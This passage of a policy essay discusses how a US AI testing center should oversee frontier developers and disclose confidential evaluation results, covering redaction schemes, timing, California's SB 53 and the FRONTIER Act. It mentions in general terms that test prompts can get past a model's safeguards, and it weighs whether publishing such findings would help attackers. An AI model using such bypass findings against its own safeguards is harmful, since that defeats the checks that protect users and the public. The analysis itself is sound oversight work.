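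Bank supervision gives this argument only partial support. Silicon Valley Bank's supervisors had found many problems and had the power to force the bank to fix them, but acted too slowly. One danger Wills lists is capture, in which supervisors become too deferential to the companies they oversee, especially when those companies pay much better than the government. He replies that public service and real decision-making authority can attract good people. That may be true of some, but CAISI's small budget and rapid turnover of directors suggest that the government would also have to pay more. The OCC gets its money from fees on the banks it supervises, and a few very large AI developers could easily fund a supervisor the same way.

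Bank supervisors also try to prevent capture by moving examiners between banks every few years and by examining the same issue at several banks at once. With only five developers, both methods conflict with confidentiality, because each examiner would learn several rivals' secrets.

Supervisors could also use their discretion arbitrarily, as Wills acknowledges. The withdrawal of Fable 5 is a reason to take this risk seriously, but it also supports his proposal, because a supervisor who had worked with Anthropic for months could have judged Amazon's report with more knowledge than officials had during a day of tense phone calls. But the same supervisor would give a hostile administration many quieter ways to hurt a company, such as endless requests for documents. Expertise doesn't protect against that, so developers would still need written reasons for decisions and quick access to a court.

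Wills also warns that supervision could spread to matters that other regulators handle better. He would limit it to the most serious risks and the companies with the most capable models. A computing threshold is a simple way to pick those companies, though it could miss a developer that reached the same capabilities with less computing power.

Finally, access to developers' secrets would make supervisors a target for hackers. Wills answers that supervisors would need robust security, but intruders got into the OCC's email even though the agency had been examining banks for 160 years. A supervisor with compulsory powers would also collect the material that developers now choose to withhold, which is probably their most sensitive. Reading it on the developer's own systems would therefore matter even more for a supervisor than it does for CAISI.

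## How much should the public learn from confidential evaluations?

An institute that sees developers' confidential information also has to decide what to tell the public. CAISI published some of its findings about AI models until June 2026, when administration officials reportedly told it to stop, and it had not resumed by early November. It could publish most of its conclusions about a model fairly safely if it withheld the methods that make the model do harm. It is less clear when CAISI should publish, and who would notice if officials hid a result to avoid embarrassment.

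### The order to stop publishing

On June 9, The Wall Street Journal reported, citing unnamed sources, that officials had told CAISI to pause its public reports while the government carried out the executive order that President Trump had signed a week earlier. Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, was one of those officials, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, which relays the story. Officials were worried that models such as Anthropic's Mythos could help with cyberattacks or biological weapons. CAISI could keep testing models and working with other agencies. Some officials thought the order gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing, so this was partly a dispute over who would be in charge.

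*White House Restricts Public AI Safety Reports Amid Security Concerns* (Mahasenan, 2026) reports officials' argument that publishing some findings could expose sensitive information about frontier systems. Critics replied that public reports had helped hold developers to account in a voluntary program. Confidentiality may also hurt developers, because cooperating with the government does less for a company's reputation if the public never sees the results.

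On June 26 Senator Ted Budd, a North Carolina Republican, asked the White House to let CAISI publish its research "to the extent possible". He pointed out in his letter that CAISI had warned American businesses about security flaws in models from DeepSeek, a Chinese developer (Office of Sen. Budd, 2026). That example weakens the case for a general pause. DeepSeek's models are open, so CAISI did not need a developer's secrets to test them. An attacker might learn something from a report that a model is insecure, but the report would also inform companies that are about to install the model.

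Budd also noted that the order lets the director of the National Security Agency decide when to share the results of the agency's classified cyber tests with developers and researchers. A developer might therefore not learn how its own model scored.

The reported reason for the pause has become less convincing with time. The White House finished its testing framework in August, according to CBS News (2026). According to ABC News, Congress started asking that month why CAISI's reports had stopped, and in November the White House did not answer specific questions about the center. In July, Kelley (2026) described a newer NIST platform that grades models' performance in certain areas, but those grades don't measure how easily a criminal could misuse a model.

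### Who needs to know what?

Suppose CAISI tests the developer's new model and largely confirms the developer's capability report. The model breaks into a simulated water plant in 6 of 20 attempts, and a certain series of prompts gets past its safeguards.

A hospital choosing a model wants to know how easily someone could use the model to attack a network like the hospital's, and whether other models are safer. A few plain sentences would be enough, as long as they are published before the hospital signs a contract.

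Researchers need more detail. Six successes in 20 attempts could be alarming or trivial, depending on how well defended the simulated plant was, what tools the model had and how long it ran. With those details, researchers could repeat the test on another model. They would seldom need the prompts that got past the safeguards.

Investors may care most about what the government will do with the finding. After the White House asked OpenAI to limit its next model in June, Semafor's *White House limits OpenAI model release* mentioned a report that OpenAI was considering delaying its stock market listing, though executives were also nervous about SpaceX's volatile debut. If a bad result can lead officials to restrict a model, anyone who hears about it early can profit, so CAISI should release such results to everyone at once.

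To judge whether the institute is doing its job, Congress needs to know which models it tested, what it found and whether anyone fixed the problems. Developers' own accounts may not be enough. In August 2026, Representative Greg Casar led dozens of members in asking OpenAI and Anthropic about recent security lapses. Both companies replied, but Casar's office complained that neither had disclosed as much as the members requested (*Casar Responds to OpenAI, Anthropic, Demands Greater Transparency About Major Security Lapses*, 2026).

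Allied governments have the best claim to the full details, including the prompts, because people in their countries will use the same model and some of these governments have testers who could check the findings. They can get the details privately, as the American institute did from its British counterpart in 2024.

### Three ways to publish the capability report

CAISI could follow bank supervisors, follow European drug regulators, or combine its results into anonymous summaries. The public would see roughly this much of the capability report:

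| Part of the report | Bank-style secrecy | European-style redaction | Anonymous summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer and model | Hidden | Published | Removed |
| Score on the water-plant test | Hidden | Published | Combined with other models' scores |
| Prompts that beat the safeguards | Hidden | Redacted, with a reason | Omitted |
| Unpatched flaw in a pump controller | Hidden | Redacted until someone fixes it | Mentioned in general terms, if at all |
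| Dangers nobody tested for | Hidden | Published | Perhaps counted |

Bank supervisors keep their ratings confidential partly because a bad one could start a run that destroys a sound bank. A developer might lose customers over a bad result from CAISI, but its model would work just as well for those who stayed. The argument that confidentiality encourages candor applies better to AI, since developers cooperate by choice and might share less information if they expected it to become public.

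Bank supervisors publish their final enforcement orders. CAISI has no power to issue such orders, so complete secrecy about its evaluations would leave the public with less information than bank customers get. If CAISI opened its files only after a disaster, as the Federal Reserve did after Silicon Valley Bank failed, people would learn of its warnings too late to act on them.

European-style redaction would give the hospital and the researchers most of what they need. The FRONTIER Act, the US House bill on private assessments of developers, shows how this might work for AI. Within 30 days of receiving an assessment, a developer would have to post a summary and a redacted copy. It could black out trade secrets, security details and anything dangerous to the public, but only as far as "reasonably necessary", and it would have to describe what it removed and why. If the US attorney general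 or a participating state attorney general thought a redaction was too broad, the Commerce Department would have 30 days to review it.

In one way this is more open than EMA's procedure, because EMA doesn't publish companies' justifications. But EMA checks every proposed redaction before publication and has rejected most of those made on commercial grounds. Under the bill, the developer would decide first, and ordinary readers could not ask for a review. The review procedure also wouldn't cover the separate safety report that a developer must publish when it releases a model, though the department would get an unredacted copy.

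Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, found a similar weakness in OpenAI's proposal for a federal law. A developer would write its own safety report and decide what to leave out, under categories "broad enough to absorb almost anything". Khan recommends a fixed list of contents, someone to settle disputes over redactions, and a full copy for a regulator. CAISI would be in a better position with its own reports, because the developer could propose redactions and CAISI could make the final decision.

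Anonymous summaries would help Congress and researchers follow trends, such as whether safeguards are getting harder to beat, but they would be of little use to a hospital choosing a model. If CAISI announced that three of five developers' models had broken into a simulated plant, buyers would have reason to suspect all five developers, including the two whose models had not.

### When should a report come out?

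Drug regulators can publish once they approve or reject a drug. AI models have no approval date, so CAISI would need another trigger.

The obvious time to publish test results is the model's public release, because that is when most people start using it. The FRONTIER Act would require a developer's safety report by the time it deploys a model. But developers now often release models in stages, as Anthropic did with Mythos and OpenAI with GPT-5.6. The bill would let a developer postpone its public report if customers had to keep the deployment confidential for security reasons, as long as the Commerce Department received the report. Many companies could be using a model before the public learned how it did in tests. If reports were tied to public release, a model that a developer used only internally would never require one.

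A fixed delay would partly solve this. CAISI could publish 90 days after the first outside customer gets a model, whatever the developer calls the arrangement. Officials would also find it harder to postpone a bad result past an election or a stock market listing. But a hospital buying a model next week can't wait 90 days, and that may still be too soon to publish a flaw that nobody has fixed.

CAISI could instead wait to publish until the developer fixes the flaw. People who find flaws in ordinary software often tell the maker privately and publish after a deadline, commonly 90 days, even if there is still no fix. Without a deadline, a developer could keep a finding secret by not fixing the problem. A technique for getting past one AI model's safeguards may also work on a competitor's, so CAISI would have to check other models before it published the technique.

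The best trigger for publication depends on the part of the report. CAISI could publish the score and a description of the test when the model was released to the public or 90 days after its first outside use, whichever came first. It could disclose the flaw in the pump controller once the manufacturer had fixed it or the deadline had passed. Working instructions for a pathogen should stay secret unless a review found that they had become harmless.

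Emergency orders need a separate rule. Under the FRONTIER Act, the commerce secretary could suspend a model for up to 45 days with a provisional order. The bill does not require the secretary to publish that order. If officials had used one against Anthropic in June and lifted it after 18 days, the public would have been entitled to the reasons for lifting it but not to the order itself.

### What does California publish?

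California already combines public reports with confidential ones. SB 53, which became law on September 29, 2025, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025), requires developers to publish a report before they release a new frontier model. They can redact trade secrets and security details but must explain why and keep the originals for five years, as PolicyRisk's *SB 53* explains. The state also receives reports that the public can't see:

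- **Safety incidents.** Developers must report a critical incident within 15 days of discovering it, or within a day if it could soon kill or badly hurt someone.
- **Internal use.** Large developers send summaries of any catastrophic risks from using their own models, normally every three months.
- **Employees' reports.** The law has a separate chapter on these.

The official digest, reproduced by CalMatters, lists all of these as exempt from the California Public Records Act. The state can share incident and employee reports with the legislature, the governor or other agencies, but according to the text on Counsel Stack, officials must first "strongly consider" risks to trade secrets, security and public safety. As with FOIA, the exemption alone does not keep a report out of a lawsuit.

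Starting January 1, 2027, California's Office of Emergency Services must produce an annual report of anonymous, combined information about safety incidents. The attorney general must publish a similar summary of employees' reports. According to the California Legislature's analysis, the Office's report covers incidents, so it doesn't have to include the internal-use summaries, and the public may learn least about the models that developers use only internally. It is unclear how informative the annual reports will be, especially for a year with only one or two serious incidents.

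SB 53 is in force, but Congress may override it. The FRONTIER Act would stop states from enforcing laws that impose "new substantive obligations" on developers concerning transparency, auditing or incident reports about catastrophic risks. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Trahan's office (2026) names SB 53 as one of the laws the clause is aimed at, which would weaken any argument by California that SB 53's obligations are no longer new. In August the bill was still pending in committee, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925*, and a member of Congress was pushing for a committee vote in September, according to Kelley's *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* (2026).

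If Congress passed the bill unchanged, its ban on state laws would apparently start at once, while the Commerce Department would have 180 days to set up a way to receive incident reports. The department's first anonymous summary for Congress and the president would not be due until January 2028. Khan warned in June that a federal law could create this kind of gap. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* predicts that the office in charge would be "unprepared" and "underpowered".

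### Would published results help attackers?

Publication could save attackers a lot of work. If CAISI reported that one model was much better than its competitors at breaking into water plants, criminals would know which one to use. A report that a certain kind of prompt beats the safeguards would narrow their search even if CAISI withheld the exact words. Knowing how a car crumples doesn't help anyone cause a crash, so the public data from the government's car crash tests, which ABC News compares with AI testing, doesn't carry the same risk.

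How much attackers gain from a published evaluation depends on how hard it would be to get the same information themselves. Once a model is public, a skilled attacker can try it on a practice network. Amazon's researchers did something similar with Fable 5 within days of its release. Skilled attackers would therefore probably learn little from a hacking score that they couldn't find out on their own.

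Testing whether a model's advice about pathogens works is much harder, because it takes a laboratory and rare skills. CAISI should say less about those results. It might report that a model crossed a danger threshold without saying which steps the model helped with most.

Secrecy also harms defenders. A hospital can't prepare for an attack it has never heard of, and it may install a model without knowing that its safeguards are weak.

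### Who checks the institute?

If CAISI publishes nothing, outsiders can't tell whether it tests models well or reports what it finds. ABC News reports that the center's officials were recently asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics worry that officials could alter or tone down findings to please the technology industry, while others think the move could bring the center more prominence and money. The Brennan Center's *Trump’s Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) argues that the administration's cuts to agencies and its openness to outside interests undermine trust in its oversight of AI. None of this shows that anyone has changed a result, but officials can't easily prove that no one has if the results are secret.

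The pause also lets developers quote CAISI selectively. The public had to take Anthropic's word for CAISI's praise of Fable 5's safeguards, and a developer that got a bad result would have little reason to announce it. Banks are not allowed to advertise praise from their examiners. CAISI could adopt the same ban, or its agreements could let it publish its own summary when a developer cites a result.

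The risk from attackers is a good reason to redact reports but a weak reason to publish nothing, because a report can still be useful with the prompts removed, and outsiders can't assess a test they don't know about. At a minimum, CAISI could publish a list of the models it has tested, with the dates, the kinds of danger it looked for, any limits on its access, and the number of serious problems still unfixed. Even without scores, the list would show whether CAISI had skipped a company's model or stopped testing.

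### Reporting to Congress in private

Congress could see information that is too dangerous to publish. Under the FRONTIER Act, the commerce secretary would have three days after issuing an emergency order to send it to four congressional committees, with the reasons for it and any technical assessment. These submissions would be unclassified as far as practicable but could include a classified annex. At least twice a year, the committees would also get a report on the use of these powers.

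Neither the FRONTIER Act nor Moran's incident-reporting bill would require CAISI to tell Congress about its ordinary evaluations. Congress could require a closed briefing every six months on every model tested, every serious problem still unfixed, and every report that officials had blocked CAISI from publishing. Information about blocked reports would have been especially useful in 2026, when members spent months asking why the reports had stopped.

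Closed briefings can be a weak check if legislators can't get expert help. In 2003, after a secret briefing on a surveillance program, Senator Jay Rockefeller wrote to the vice president that he could not properly evaluate the program, because he was neither a technician nor a lawyer and the rules stopped him from consulting his staff. A legislator who heard that a model had broken into a simulated water plant in 6 of 20 attempts would have the same difficulty evaluating that result without expert help.

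Congress could let a few technical staff with security clearances attend the briefings and read the full evaluations. It could also ask the Government Accountability Office, which can already see PCII, to compare a sample of CAISI's public summaries with the full versions and report publicly whether they match.
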